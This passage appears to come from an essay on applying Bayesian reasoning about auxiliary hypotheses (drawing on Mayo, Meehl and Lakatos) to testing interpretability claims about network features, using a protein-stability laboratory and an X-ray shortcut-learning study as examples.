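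The laboratory can become more confident in its auxiliary assumptions by first testing a known positive case, a change that others have already shown to stabilise a protein through the same kind of pattern. It would score the change with the feature, convert the score to degrees, and then make and measure the protein. If this control passes 95% of the time when the auxiliaries hold and 5% of the time when they don't, one pass raises their probability from 0.60 to 0.97. A failure of the real prediction would then lower the hypothesis's probability to about 0.08 instead of 0.30.

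A control supports only the assumptions that it shares with the real test. For example, a reference protein with a known melting temperature tests the instrument but not the label or the calibration. Without a positive control, a negative result has many possible explanations, which made the chance-level score of the Alzheimer's classifier on Parkinson's patients hard to interpret.

In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the ablation test detected 90% of the known positive cases in the smaller language model. The test supported 40% of the labels there, and correcting for missed effects raises that share only to about 44%, if real effects are as easy to detect as the known cases. Most of the unsupported labels therefore probably lack the specific effect.

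Someone has to supply the 0.6 in these calculations, and a researcher who wants to save a hypothesis can always choose a lower number. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that such calculations do not solve the problem of what to blame for a failed prediction. She thinks scientists often do solve it, by testing the auxiliaries separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a similar view on Popper's behalf, arguing that auxiliaries can pass severe tests just as theories can. Mayo is right that the formula can't supply its own inputs, but it does show why the separate tests are worth doing. A laboratory that records its value of *a* before the experiment also can't lower it afterwards.

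### Which hypotheses deserve a defence

Astronomers had good reason to look for a new planet before giving up on Newton's laws, which had already yielded many precise, correct predictions. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described this kind of defence as protecting a theory's "hard core" by blaming the assumptions around it. Meehl accepted the defence only if the theory already had "lots of money in the bank", as quoted in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*. A theory earns this credit through risky predictions that succeed or come close, in line with Salmon's principle.

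The earlier arithmetic gives the same advice. Here the auxiliaries start at 0.60 in every row, and only the starting probability of the hypothesis differs:

| Hypothesis before | Hypothesis after a failure | Auxiliaries after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

If the hypothesis has a strong record, a failed prediction is mostly evidence against the auxiliary assumptions, so it makes sense to look for the fault there. The failure provides almost no evidence about them if the hypothesis was doubtful to begin with.

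A newly labelled feature may well belong in the bottom row. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that the main obstacle is often the network rather than its interpreters, because models can predict well without learning the mechanism behind the data. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models of gene activity in single cells. Between 45% and 59% of features matched known biology, but the figure for specific knowledge of which genes control which was only 6.2%. The features mostly reflected genes that are active together. If a causal claim started with a probability of 0.062, a successful prediction would raise it to only about 0.54, even with auxiliaries at 0.95.

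A new feature has no record of risky successes of this kind, because neither a well-scored label nor the network's general accuracy counts as one. The easiest way to build that record is to predict, within stated ranges, measurements that already exist but that the laboratory hasn't seen, such as those of another group's published variants. Suppose the hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.10 and makes two successful predictions as risky as the one above, each with its own auxiliary assumptions at 0.60. Its probability rises to about 0.94, and a later failure would lower it only to 0.87. After that failure, it would be reasonable to suspect the calibration before the hypothesis.

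The laboratory's successes with other features make a failure count more heavily against the new hypothesis, even if the laboratory cites them in its defence. Those successes largely support the auxiliary assumptions that the autoencoder, the calibration and the measurements are reliable, which makes it harder to blame the failure on them.

Even when a hypothesis has a good record, researchers should not accept just any explanation for a failed prediction. According to *Appraising and Amending Theories*, a repair should draw on the theory's own ideas and lead to new predictions that succeed. Suppose the laboratory explains its result of 0.4 degrees by saying that another chemical bond already holds that part of the enzyme together. This is a good repair if the researchers then predict that the pattern will add about 4 degrees once they remove the bond, and it does. If they cannot draw any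 new prediction from the explanation, they have only made the hypothesis harder to refute.

### Can a success count if a failure would not?

A laboratory that counts its successes but defends its hypothesis after failures seems open to Meehl's 1978 complaint about "heads I win, tails you lose". Mayo replies in *Heads I win, tails you lose?* that a success can be good evidence for an effect even if a failure would be no evidence against it, because a weak test may miss an effect that exists. She uses Popper's favourite example, the 1919 eclipse, against him. If all the photographs had been as blurred as those from the out-of-focus telescope in Brazil, the astronomers would have reported no bending of starlight. They would have blamed the difficulty of measuring so small an angle, and she thinks they would have been right. A failure to find the bending would have counted against Einstein only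 once later instruments could reliably detect it.

The arithmetic supports her claim. If the auxiliary assumptions have a 0.60 probability of being true, a successful prediction favours the hypothesis by about 12 to 1, while a failed one counts against it by only 2.3 to 1. If that probability is 0.20, the ratios fall to 4.6 to 1 and 1.2 to 1.

Meehl's position is closer to hers than the passage she quotes suggests. He went on to defend the practice for risky numerical predictions. If the theory and an auxiliary were both wrong, their errors would have to cancel almost exactly to give the predicted number, which would be a "very strange coincidence". He concluded that such a success supports the theory and the auxiliaries together. In the example with auxiliaries at 0.60, a success also raises their probability, from 0.60 to 0.94.

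Both of them judge a success by how improbable it would have been if the hypothesis were false, so the excuse does not apply to easy predictions. Suppose the laboratory predicts only that the melting temperature will rise, and this happens half the time unless the hypothesis and the auxiliaries all hold. If the probability that the auxiliaries hold is 0.60, a success raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.61, but a failure lowers it to 0.32. The failure is the stronger evidence in this case, and researchers who count only their successes are doing what Meehl complained about.

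### When a confounder gives the same number

Meehl's argument about coincidence assumes that the errors are unrelated, but with features they may have a common source. If heat-stable proteins in the training data mostly come from heat-loving microbes, ancestry can shape the feature, the label and the calibration, and the resulting errors will agree because of ancestry rather than coincidence.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses a study by DeGrave and co-workers, who examined networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the letters that mark the left and right sides of the image, because images of infected and healthy people came from different sources. Their performance fell by about half at new hospitals, which exposed the problem.

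Patients' positioning was harder to address, because it was correlated with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. Oh and Jin consider a case in which this is true of every population available for testing. A network that detects illness and one that detects positioning would then make identical predictions, and further testing on such patients could not distinguish them.

The same limit applies to the protein laboratory. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50, the ancestry explanation with 0.20, and the possibility that neither is right with 0.30. If ancestry predicts the same 3 to 5 degrees, a successful prediction, with the auxiliary assumptions at 0.95, raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.70 rather than 0.95. Repeating the experiment can rule out the third possibility, but it can't raise the probability of the hypothesis above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

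Oh and Jin point out that a single patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person could settle the medical question. If researchers can't find such a patient, they can edit an image to add the illness without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) recommends more generally that researchers look for conditions in which competing explanations predict different results.

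Retraining does not create such conditions, because ancestry may run through all the available data, so that every network learns it. The protein laboratory needs new proteins in which the pattern and the ancestry come apart, and an instrument that measures them without using the network:

| Stretch copied into the enzyme | If the pattern matters | If ancestry matters | If a fault adds 6 degrees to every altered protein |
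|---|---|---|---|
| from a heat-loving relative, with the pattern | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| from a cool-water relative, edited to contain the pattern | +4 | −2 | +4 |
| from a heat-loving relative, without the pattern | −2 | +4 | +4 |
| from a cool-water relative, without the pattern | −2 | −2 | +4 |

The top row is the original experiment, for which all three explanations predict the same result. The edited cool-water stretch corresponds to the ill patient in a healthy posture. If it raises the melting temperature by 3 to 5 degrees, the result favours the pattern over ancestry by about 25 to 1, because under the ancestry explanation this stretch is an ordinary change. If it lowers the melting temperature while both heat-loving stretches raise it, the feature was a marker of ancestry. The original rise of 4 degrees would still be real, and protein engineers might find it useful, but the laboratory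 would have been wrong about its cause.

The bottom row is there to catch faults in the procedure. If the laboratory measured the original enzyme on one day and all the altered ones on another, a difference between the two days could look like an effect of the pattern. Measuring all five proteins together, in random order, would prevent this.
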